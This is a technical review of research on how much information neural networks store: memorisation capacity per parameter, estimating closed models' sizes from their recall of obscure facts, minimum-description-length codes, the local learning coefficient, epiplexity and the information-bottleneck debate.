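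The junk slowed the learning of the useful facts. It did not fill up the weights, since the model learned almost nothing about the people it described. More training helped, but a lot more was needed. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, the model still stored 3 times less after 300 exposures, 1.5 times less after 600 and 1.3 times less after 1,000. When the junk seven-eighths of the data instead described the same 1,000 people again and again, it did not reduce the capacity for useful facts.

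Allen-Zhu and Li removed most of the damage by putting the same special token in front of every useful biography. At 100 exposures, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. At 300 exposures, the model stored as much as one trained for 100 exposures without junk. The model was given no explanation of the token, so it must have learned during training to associate it with text worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend starting each web page in the training data with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org, to get the same effect. That is a reasonable extension, but the experiment used one artificial marker and two clearly separate kinds of text, while real websites mix useful and useless pages.

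### Wikipedia, textbooks and Wikidata

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li say that this exceeds the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia. They estimate from large publishers' catalogues that there are at most 100,000 distinct textbooks, which at 160,000 words each gives 16 billion words. They offer only their belief that these 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

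The claim holds only if the text contains less than about 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. The paper's sample biography contains 47.6 bits in 54 words, or about 0.9 bits per word, not counting the name. At that density, Wikipedia and the textbooks would contain 18 billion bits, more than the model can hold. The true density may well be lower, because textbooks repeat one another. It could also be higher, and much of what a textbook teaches doesn't break down into names, attributes and values. The claim is safer for Wikipedia alone, which would need more than 3 bits per word to exceed the model's capacity.

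Even a model large enough to hold these facts may not learn them all, because how much it stores depends on how often it sees each fact in training. The figure of 14 billion bits assumes 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the same model would hold 7 billion bits. Many facts in Wikipedia appear on one page and hardly anywhere else. When Allen-Zhu and Li published the paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, they kept the figure of 2 bits per parameter in the abstract but left out the claim that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

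Capacity also grows linearly with size in experiments with real facts. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), a model with 55 million parameters could learn 1 million facts with 80% accuracy, and one with 160 million parameters could learn 7 million. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used a table with 22 attributes for each of 10 million companies. They gave the model a company and an attribute, and counted the fact as memorised only if the model produced exactly the right value. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could memorise 95%. A line fitted to the capacities of models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting the token-embedding table, correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger.

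Training time mattered about as much as it did for the invented biographies. Capacity followed the curve

C = C* − a × exp(−bE),

where E is the number of passes through the data, C* is the final capacity, and a and b are constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the model could memorise almost no set of facts to the required accuracy, and capacity levelled off at about 1,000. To check the final value, Lu and colleagues gave the model 10% more facts than C*, and it failed to learn them all in 3,000 passes.

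They then repeated the experiment with Wikidata, a public database of facts. They estimate that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters to memorise all of its roughly 15 billion triples in 100 passes. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's claim, which concerns a different collection. A 7-billion-parameter model that stores 14 billion bits would have less than one bit for each Wikidata triple, so it would be too small to hold Wikidata by either estimate.

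The figure of 1,000 billion is very uncertain because Lu and colleagues extended their line to a model more than 3,000 times larger than any they had trained. They also counted facts, not bits, which makes the result hard to compare with others. Their figure works out to about 67 parameters per fact. At 1 bit per parameter, the rate Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures, each fact would take as much space as four birth dates.

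Part of the explanation may be that models store some facts more than once. Lu and colleagues trained a model to name a company's legal representative and also to name the company when given the representative. One direction follows from the other, yet learning both took as much capacity as learning two unrelated sets of facts. The same happened when the training data included the longitudes of companies as well as the differences between them. Only closely related attributes of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type, shared capacity. Ordinary text states the same fact in many forms, so learning a collection of facts from it can take much more capacity than the number of distinct bits in the collection.

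Training order also affected what the model retained. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on one set of facts and then on another, the second set largely overwrote the first. A rare fact has more time to fade between appearances, which may be one reason models recall rare facts so badly.

### From experiments to released models

Developers don't give every fact 1,000 exposures, and outsiders seldom know how many a fact had. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at how recall varies with model size and topic coverage. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. An automated checker compared the authors, title, year and other details with library databases.

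For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, none of them mixtures of experts, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log10 P + β log10 S + γ).

P is the number of parameters and S is the number of publications on the topic. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Model size and topic coverage together accounted for 60% of the variation in quality. Because the formula adds the two logarithms, a small model can do as well on a well-covered topic as a large model does on an obscure one.

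Smith and colleagues explain this in terms of signal and noise. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their representations overlap and interfere. More training text on a topic strengthens the signal, and a larger network has less interference. The formula fits this account, but they acknowledge that other explanations could produce the same curve. The number of publications is also an ambiguous measure, because a larger field has more papers to remember as well as more text about each of the famous ones. And since the models generated the lists of references themselves, the sample could be skewed toward those they recall best. The experiment supports the effect of exposure in released models but does not test whether they store 2 bits per parameter.

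How well a model recalls a fact also seems to depend on how often its training text states that particular fact, and not only on how often it mentions the subject. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models about institutions, places and works from Wikidata. The models got 30% of names and 26% of founding years right for obscure subjects, compared with 73% of names but only 47% of years for prominent ones. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge without saying when it opened, so a model would see its name far more often than its opening year.

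### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Li's main aim was to estimate a model's size from how much it knows. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, but anyone can ask the models questions. If storing facts takes parameters, a model that recalls more obscure facts should be larger. Li chose facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, and called the questions "probes", though they are unrelated to probing classifiers.

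The 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of 200. About two-thirds concern Wikidata entries or computer scientists, and the language model GPT-5 generated most of the rest. To assign the tiers, Li used six "landmark" models of increasing size, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is unknown. A question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that could answer it, or into the seventh tier if none could. For example, a first-tier question is what the capital of Norway is, a fifth-tier question is when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and a seventh-tier question is which country Tadekho Hill is in.

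In the revised version of the paper, Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are known because their weights are published. The models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, and the line accounts for 91.0% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910). Li estimates a closed model's size by finding the point on the line that matches its score.

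The slope depends partly on how Li built the test. By definition, a landmark model with 1 trillion parameters answers four more of the seven tiers than one with 0.5 billion. Four tiers are 57 percentage points, or about 17 for each tenfold increase in size, which is close to the slope of the fitted line. The close fit of the other models is still evidence, because the test's design doesn't force models from other developers to fall near the line. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the actual size, and 86% were within a factor of 3.

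Some predictions were far off. Nemotron-70B was predicted to have about 490 billion parameters but has 70 billion, and Llama 4 Scout was predicted to have 18 billion but has 109 billion. Small differences in accuracy produce large differences in estimated size, because one percentage point changes the estimate by about 16%. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which corresponds to only eight percentage points of accuracy.

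The first version of the paper, from April 2026, became known for its estimate that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, has 9.7 trillion parameters. In May, two outside researchers reran the code and found two serious problems. The first was in the scoring. Each wrong answer subtracted a point, so a model that guessed a lot could score below zero on a difficult tier. The code raised every negative tier score to zero, although the paper stated that it didn't.

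This floor mainly helped small models, which guess more often and are usually wrong. A model with 5 right and 90 wrong answers out of 100 should score −0.85 on that tier, but it received 0. Removing the floor lowers the small models' scores and makes the line through all the models steeper, so the same difference in score corresponds to a smaller difference in size. With the floor, a ten-point lead implied a model 4.8 times as large. Correcting both problems reduced this to 2.3 times.

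The second problem was faulty questions. The researchers flagged 131 as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several people or places shared a name. One in four questions about computer scientists had this defect. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The researchers did not consider this estimate reliable either.

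Li thanked them in the revised version and stopped penalizing wrong answers, so the floor no longer has any effect. A separate check removed 89 questions, and the paper now gives its estimates as ranges. It also withdraws an earlier claim that every model scored close to zero on the seventh tier, because the penalty had caused those scores.

| Analysis | Wrong answers | Questions | R² | Estimate for GPT-5.5, in trillions of parameters (90% interval) |
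|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | lose a point, but no tier below zero | 1,400 | 0.917 | 9.7 (3.2–29.0) |
| Re-analysis | lose a point, no floor | 1,269 | 0.815 | 1.5 (0.26–8.3) |
| Revised version | score zero | 1,311 | 0.910 | 4.7 (1.5–15.1) |

The intervals in the table show only how widely the open models scatter around each line. The choice of scoring rule adds at least as much uncertainty. Estimates for GPT-5.5 have ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty, floor and reference models used. A better fit to the open models isn't enough to choose between rules, since Li found that rules with almost the same R² could give estimates two or three times apart. The largest open model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so an estimate of 4.7 trillion also depends on the line continuing well beyond the data. OpenAI has not published the true size, and none of these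 figures is established.

Dropping the penalty also put models that decline to answer at a disadvantage. Declining now scores the same as a wrong guess, and it forgoes the points that lucky guesses would have brought. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, is 892 billion parameters, while the estimate for the later Opus 4.8 is 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals, not to a smaller model. The revised paper treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

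Among open mixture-of-experts models, whose sizes don't have to be guessed as those of closed models do, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number active for each token, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, though the R² values probably exaggerate the difference because the models have similar numbers of active parameters.

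The other finding is that models of a given size have become more accurate on Li's questions only slowly, if at all. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33, which includes zero. The rise would be 1.29 points a month if these questions followed the Densing Law, a proposed rule that the ability developers can fit into a given number of parameters doubles about every 3.5 months. On many tests of reasoning, by contrast, small models now match much larger ones from a few years ago.

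This result held in the re-analysis. The outside researchers allowed for differences between developers and model families, removed the landmark models, and tried the scoring with and without the floor. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero in every case. The researchers pointed out that this doesn't refute the Densing Law in general, because the law isn't about recalling rare facts.

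Models of the same size have not come to know more, but this doesn't show that they have reached a fixed limit on bits per parameter. Accuracy would stay flat at such a limit, and it would also stay flat if the models had room to spare and developers kept giving rare facts about the same number of exposures. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to train models of one size on the same obscure facts, with more exposures each time, and see where recall stops improving.

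## How much of its training data's structure ends up in the weights?

Allen-Zhu and Li could count the bits their models had learned because they had generated every fact themselves. Real text and photographs contain regularities such as grammar, arithmetic and the shapes of objects, and nobody has a full list of these to check a model against. Researchers can still measure how much a model of the regularities shortens the data. The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed, counts the cost of the model too:

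description length = bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model.

Without the first term, a model could reduce the second term to zero by containing a copy of the data. A table of all three-digit sums is such a copy and saves nothing overall, unlike the short procedure for adding taught in school.

Random labels have no such procedure. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses a counting argument to show that, whatever the code, fewer than one random labelling in a thousand can be shortened by more than 11 bits, because there are too few short messages to give each labelling its own. The network that memorised the random CIFAR-10 labels therefore moved the labels' bits from the data into the weights without reducing the total.

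Almost no network appears to shorten its training data when the bits needed to write out its weights are counted. Without a model, the CIFAR-10 labels take 166,000 bits, whether they are true or random, while a million 32-bit weights take 32 million. Even the compressed networks that Blier and Ollivier looked up, which were built to fit on small devices, needed more than 14 million bits. To find out whether networks shorten their data, researchers need a more compact way to describe the weights.

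### The variational code

In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp described a network's weights only as precisely as the task requires. Suppose a sender has labelled photographs and a receiver has the same photographs without labels. Before training, they agree on a prior, a probability distribution α over the weights. Training gives the sender a second distribution, β, concentrated on weights that predict the labels well.

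The sender draws one setting of the weights, w, from β and transmits it with a code based on α, which takes −log2 α(w) bits. Sending the labels then takes −log2 p(labels | photographs, w) bits. Once the receiver has the labels, he can repeat the training to work out β.

This allows a refund. To draw w, the sender needs random bits, and she can take them from some other message that she wants to send anyway. The receiver knows both β and w, so he can recover those bits, and there are −log2 β(w) of them on average. (Rounding w to more decimal places adds equally to the cost and the refund, so the precision cancels out.) Subtracting the refund and averaging over β gives the variational code length:

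L = E[−log2 p(labels | photographs, w)] + KL(β‖α), where KL(β‖α) = E[log2 (β(w)/α(w))].

The first term is the expected code length of the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in bits how far training has moved the distribution over weights.

A weight needs fewer bits when the loss tolerates more noise in it. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1. If any value within an interval of width 0.5 works equally well, β can cover that whole interval, and the weight needs log2(2/0.5) = 2 bits. If the value must lie within an interval of width 0.002, it needs about 10 bits. A weight that has no effect on the output can keep its prior distribution and needs no bits. The networks of Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, which store a thousand labels in the digits of one weight, save no bits this way, because even slight noise would destroy the labels.

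### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, does not transmit the weights. Suppose the sender has 4,000 photographs, each with one of ten possible labels, and divides them into four blocks of 1,000. The losses in this example are invented.

1. Neither side has a trained network yet, so the first block takes log2 10 = 3.32 bits per label, or 3,322 bits.
2. Both sides train the same network on the first block, with the same random seed, and obtain identical weights. The network predicts the second block at 1.5 bits per label, which takes 1,500 bits.
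3. Both retrain on the first two blocks. The third block takes 800 bits.
4. Both retrain on the first three blocks. The fourth block takes 500 bits.

The message is 6,122 bits long, compared with 13,288 without a network. Using more blocks would follow the network's progress more closely, but each block requires another round of training.

To estimate how much of the message ended up in the weights, the sender trains the network on all four blocks and uses it to encode the same labels again. If this takes 1,200 bits, the estimate is 6,122 − 1,200 = 4,922 bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret and treats it as a penalty for the model's complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes it as the area between the curve and its final level on a graph of the loss during training.

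The estimate can include memorised details as well as structure. With random labels, every block would take at least about 3,322 bits, while a final network that had memorised the labels would need almost none. The difference would total about 13,288 bits, even though the code had not shortened the data. Comparing losses on examples the network has not yet trained on avoids this problem.

### How far apart the two codes are

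Blier and Ollivier applied both codes to CIFAR-10 and to MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. For each code, they tried several networks and kept the one with the shortest total code length.

| Code | MNIST labels (bits) | Accuracy on new digits | CIFAR-10 labels (bits) | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
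| Online | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

The paper's text gives slightly worse results for the variational code than its table does, including 24,100 bits on MNIST. With either set of results, the online code was a fifth or a sixth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10.

Both lengths account for the model itself as well as the data, so networks with far more parameters than training labels do compress their data. The gap between the two lengths also shows that a variational estimate can be several times too high. Because the estimate is an upper limit on the description length, a large value may mean only that the code is inefficient.

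Variational training directly minimises the length of the variational code, yet the code did badly, and Blier and Ollivier could not say why. They suggest that the optimisation may fall short, or that β has too simple a form. They gave each weight an independent normal distribution, which cannot represent how a change in one weight could make up for a change in another. Different priors gave similar results, so they doubt that the prior was the cause. Variational training also favoured small networks, so the table does not compare the two codes on the same network.

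The online code is also inefficient at first, because a large network predicts badly when it has seen few examples. The best CIFAR-10 network tested beat uniform guessing after 1,000 labels but needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions.

When they trained a network on random MNIST labels with the variational method, the KL term fell to zero, and they concluded that the weights contained no information. This conclusion holds for a network whose training penalizes every bit it stores. Ordinary training has no such penalty, and a network that reproduces random labels after ordinary training must have stored them.

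In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov later used both codes to measure how easily a probe can extract a property.

### Information in the weights

The KL term is also the basis of a measure that Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto proposed in *On the Emergence of Invariance and Disentangling in Deep Representations* (2017). They define the information in the weights as the mutual information between the weights and the training set, I(w;D). If each possible training set D leads to its own distribution β_D, then, averaging over training sets,

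average KL(β_D‖α) = I(w;D) + KL(β̄‖α),

where β̄ is the average of all the distributions β_D. The KL term therefore overstates the mutual information unless the prior happens to equal β̄. Nobody can calculate β̄ for a real network, since it would require training on every dataset that might have been collected.

In practice the result depends on the prior. If the prior in the earlier example spread the weight between −8 and 8 instead of −1 and 1, specifying the interval of width 0.5 would take 5 bits instead of 2. A million such weights would take 5 million bits instead of 2 million, although the trained network would behave identically. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes the choice of prior as seemingly arbitrary, proposes codes that adapt it, and proves that such codes exist for one type of transformer.

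The measure also depends on how much noise is added to the weights. Training with a fixed random seed gives one exact setting of the weights, and almost any change to the data alters that setting slightly. The exact weights would then identify the dataset, and I(w;D) would equal the dataset's full entropy, however little the network had learned. Adding noise to the weights obscures these slight differences, so I(w;D) falls as the noise increases.

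Despite this, the measure has a practical use, because a model with a short description cannot do much worse on new data than on its training data. Only a few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the training data by luck. A PAC-Bayes bound makes this precise. For a model with a code of L bits and n independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

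expected error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 5,000-bit model has an error rate at most 17 percentage points above its training error. For a 50,000-bit model the limit is 54 points, and for a 500,000-bit model it exceeds 100, so the bound is uninformative. A version of the bound for noisy weights uses KL(β‖α) in place of the code length. Any prior is valid if the researcher fixes it before seeing the data, but a poor one gives a weak bound.

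### A code for the model alone

The bound needs a code from which a receiver could rebuild the model. The online estimate is only the difference between two code lengths, so it doesn't provide such a code. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) supplies one for generative models, such as language models, by training a "student" on text that the student itself generates.

At each step the student generates a numbered list of candidate texts. A "teacher", usually a similar model trained on real data, picks one of them, and the student trains on it. The picking rule makes the chosen texts follow the teacher's distribution. A receiver with the same random seed can generate the same list, so the sender only has to transmit the number of the chosen text. If the teacher picks a kind of text that makes up one-eighth of the student's output, the sender will find one after about eight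 candidates, and its number takes about 3 bits. In general, each choice takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, which is close to zero when the two models have similar distributions.

The online code has to transmit every unpredictable word of the training text. Requential coding transmits only the difference between the teacher's predictions and the student's, and with language and image models of 100 million parameters, its code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, the code came to about 1 bit per parameter, well below the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured with random text. The figures aren't fully comparable, though, because the student may not memorize the particular texts that the teacher did.

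Qiu and colleagues also found that larger models reached a given loss with a shorter code, even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Counting parameters would have suggested a longer code. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing, and the guarantee for new data was best after about one pass.

The method describes only the student, so a developer who wants to measure an existing model has to train a student to imitate it. The code also never gets shorter, so if the student learns something early and later forgets it, the bits that encoded it stay in the total.

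### The local learning coefficient

The variational code makes a weight cheap when many of its values work. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies this property for all the weights together. Starting from a trained network's weights, it considers the volume V(ε) of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

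The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that matters much less. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so specifying a good setting takes fewer bits.

If a network has two weights, x and y, and its extra loss is x² + y², the weight settings with extra loss of at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Dividing ε by four divides the area by four, so specifying the weights takes 2 more bits. If the extra loss is only x², y has no effect on it, the settings form a strip of width 2√ε, and λ = 1/2. Dividing ε by four then adds only 1 bit. For a bowl-shaped loss with d weights, λ is d/2. Networks contain many combinations of weights that can change without affecting the output, which makes λ smaller than d/2.

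Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that a two-part code for n examples needs about λ log n bits more than a code based on the true distribution. A sample of n examples isn't enough to distinguish models whose losses differ by much less than 1/n, so describing the weights more finely would waste bits. With a million examples, log2 n is about 20, so a model with 1,000 weights and a bowl-shaped loss, which has λ = 500, needs about 10,000 extra bits. A model with λ = 50 needs about 1,000. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

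For practical compression, they argue less formally that each weight needs roughly (λ/d) log2(1/ε) bits. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points in training, they estimated λ and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher λ tolerated less rounding. A linear fit to this relationship had an R² of 0.98 over a large part of training, but it excluded the checkpoints outside that range.

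The paper describes this line both as a relationship with the number of bits per weight and as a relationship with the number of allowed values (2 to the power of the bits). The formula predicts only the relationship with bits, though the two can look alike over a short range. The formula also applies to very small increases in loss, but 0.5 is large.

The coefficient depends less on the prior than Achille and Soatto's measure does, because a different smooth prior changes the constant c but not λ. It is harder to estimate, however. The usual method moves the weights randomly around their trained values and measures the average rise in loss. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the procedure's settings and probably differs from the true λ, which nobody knows for a large transformer.

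### Epiplexity

A description length adds the bits for the model to the bits for the data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the split between the two to define how much structure a dataset offers to a learner with limited computing power. Let X be the dataset, treated as a random draw, and T a time limit. Among all programs P that can calculate the probability of any possible dataset, and also generate samples, within T steps, choose the one that minimises

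|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The expected number of bits that the data still takes with this program is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X).

For example, suppose a 100-bit program encodes a dataset in 10,000 bits, a 1,000-bit program encodes it in 6,000, and a 3,000-bit program encodes it in 5,000. The totals are 10,100, 7,000 and 8,000 bits. The second program has the smallest total, so the dataset's epiplexity is that program's length, 1,000 bits, and its time-bounded entropy is the length of the encoded data, 6,000 bits. If a longer time limit allowed a slower 500-bit program that encodes the data in 5,500 bits, the smallest total would be 6,000 bits and the epiplexity would fall to 500.

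Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program improves on guessing. A string that only repeats "01" has little of either. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. The output is simple for an observer with unlimited time, who could try every seed, but an observer with realistic time limits cannot distinguish it from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that this output has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and nearly constant epiplexity.

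Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers search among neural networks. The program consists of whatever is needed to repeat a network's training, and the time limit must cover both training the network and encoding the data. For each computing budget, they vary the network's size and the amount of training data, then pick the combination with the shortest total length. They measure the network's own length either as the area under its loss curve above the final loss or, more rigorously, with requential coding. The first method usually gives a length several times larger than the second, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order.

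### Three apparent paradoxes

In standard information theory, a deterministic calculation can't create information. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started with little more than the rules and ended up with megabytes of useful weights. The theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing time, who could work out how to play from the rules alone.

Finzi and colleagues found that programs of almost the same length can produce data with very different amounts of structure that a model can learn in limited time. Their data came from rows of 64 cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that updates every cell from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15 the models quickly learned to predict it perfectly, so the data had little entropy or epiplexity. Under rule 30 they learned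 nothing, and the data had high entropy but no epiplexity. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly, and the data had a good deal of both.

According to the same theory, the order of the data doesn't affect its total information. To test this, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either before or after the moves. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but the reverse is hard. With enough computing power, putting the position first raised both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity. With small computing budgets the difference disappeared, probably because the models learned only surface patterns common to both formats.

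The third apparent paradox is that a model trained to predict data can learn more than how to reproduce the process that generated it. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from a random table of transition probabilities, and gave the model the table with some entries missing. A model that sees the full table can read off the probabilities, and one that sees none of it can estimate them from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was missing, and the model had to learn both skills, including estimation, which the program that generated the sequences never had to do.

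Limited computing power can also force a model to learn more than the underlying rule. Under rule 54, the cells form patterns that move and collide. When models predicted a distant future row directly, their epiplexity rose with their compute budget, apparently because they were learning more about these patterns. Above a certain budget, models that wrote out the intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned to apply the simple rule step by step.

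### How much structure text and images contain

Finzi and colleagues then compared web text, chess games and small images, using 5 billion tokens of each and networks with up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. Images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because over 99% of their bits encoded unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Structure made up a tiny fraction of the total information in all three datasets. The researchers suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it gives models more broadly useful abilities than training on images. The ranking is consistent with this explanation, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

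These values describe a dataset at a given computing budget, and a particular network may have learned less structure or also memorised examples. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) uses "epiplexity" for a different quantity, the mutual information between a learner's internal state and the hidden variables of its environment.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner can extract, but that structure may be irrelevant to a given task. Finzi and colleagues trained their chess models further on two new tasks. The models originally trained with the position first were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much, but the extra structure gave them no advantage on puzzles that required finding the best move.

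## Does the information shared between a layer and the data measure what was learned?

Description lengths measure what training has put into the weights. Another approach measures how many bits the representation at each layer shares with the input and with the correct label. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that a good network keeps the bits that help to predict the label and discards the others. An experiment two years later seemed to show networks doing this during training, but other researchers then found that the result depended heavily on the method used to measure the bits.

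### The information bottleneck

Call the input X, the label Y and a layer's representation T. The ideal representation minimises

I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y),

where β is the number of input bits worth keeping for one bit about the label.

Suppose the input is a card drawn from a full pack and the label is its colour. Recording the exact card takes 5.7 bits, recording its suit takes 2, and recording its colour takes 1. Each of these determines the label, so each carries 1 bit of information about it. With β = 2, the formula gives 3.7 for the card, 0 for the suit and −1 for the colour, so the colour is the best representation because it has the lowest value. With β below 1, the colour's value is above 0, so the best representation is an empty one, whose value is 0.

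A photograph contains far more bits than its label, so an ideal layer would discard nearly all of them. Tishby and Zaslavsky also argued that a network has to compress its input to do well on new data. The n training examples give only an estimate of how much information a representation carries about the label. The estimate's error has a bound proportional to K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power of I(X;T). Each extra bit the representation keeps about the input doubles this bound, and bringing it back down takes four times as many examples. Because the bound covers the worst case, it guarantees that a heavily compressed representation will be about as informative on new data as on the training data, but a representation that keeps more bits may do just as well.

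The information plane is a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point on it, and the points move as the network trains. By the data-processing inequality, no layer can lie above or to the right of an earlier layer.

### Fitting, then compression

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked the layers of a small network across this plane. The network sorted 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes, so the input had an entropy of 12 bits and the label at most 1 bit. Its hidden layers had 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 units and used the tanh activation function, which turns any number into a value between −1 and 1.

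To count bits, they divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's activation fell into. Two inputs had the same representation if they put every unit of the layer into the same bins. The input determines the bins, so I(X;T) is the entropy of the binned representation. For example, I(X;T) is 10 bits if the 4,096 patterns form 1,024 groups of four that each share a representation, and 4 bits if they form 16 equal groups.

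The layers first gained information about both the input and the label. Then, over a longer phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression, and credited compression with the network's good performance on new data.

They also proposed that this results from stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which calculates each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches mostly change the weights in similar directions. Later, the differences between batches dominate, and the weights wander at random among settings with a low training error. On their account, this wandering erases details of the input that the network doesn't need.

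### Changing the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still did well on new data. Using a different estimator, they also found compression with tanh but not with ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits.

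A model with a single hidden unit shows why. The input is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The unit multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh, and the result goes into one of the 30 bins. With a weight of 0.1, the activations stay near zero and occupy few bins, so the binned activation carries 2.6 bits of information about the input. With a weight of 1, the activations spread almost evenly over all the bins, and the information rises to 4.9 bits. With a weight of 10, most activations are so close to −1 or 1 that they land in the two outermost bins, and the information falls to 2.0 bits. With a weight of 100, it is 1.2 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit needed to record the input's sign.

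Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh unit passes through these stages in order. At every stage, someone who knew the exact activation could recover the input, because tanh never gives two different inputs the same output. A ReLU unit outputs zero for half of the inputs and spreads the other half over more bins as its weight grows, so its binned information keeps rising.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether compression is linked to performance on new data. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed their inputs but still overfitted. Networks with purely linear units did not compress, and some generalised well while others generalised badly. Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on new data.

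Compression also does not require random batches. When Saxe and colleagues calculated every step from the full training set, the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. In networks that did not compress, the gradients from different batches still went from pointing in similar directions to pointing in different ones.

The original idea was right that a network can discard irrelevant information. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the correct output. The layer's information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose briefly and then fell, while its total information about the input increased. The network discarded the irrelevant inputs while it learned the relevant ones, so there was no separate compression phase, and measuring only the total would have missed the effect.

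### Twelve bits before and after training

The calculation needs bins because its answer is useless without them. An activation that varies continuously with a continuous input can encode that input to any precision in its unlimited decimal places, so the mutual information is infinite. If the input is instead one of 4,096 patterns, the mutual information is 12 bits whenever the patterns all produce different activations. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that with an activation function such as tanh, this holds for almost every setting of the weights, even if later layers have fewer units.

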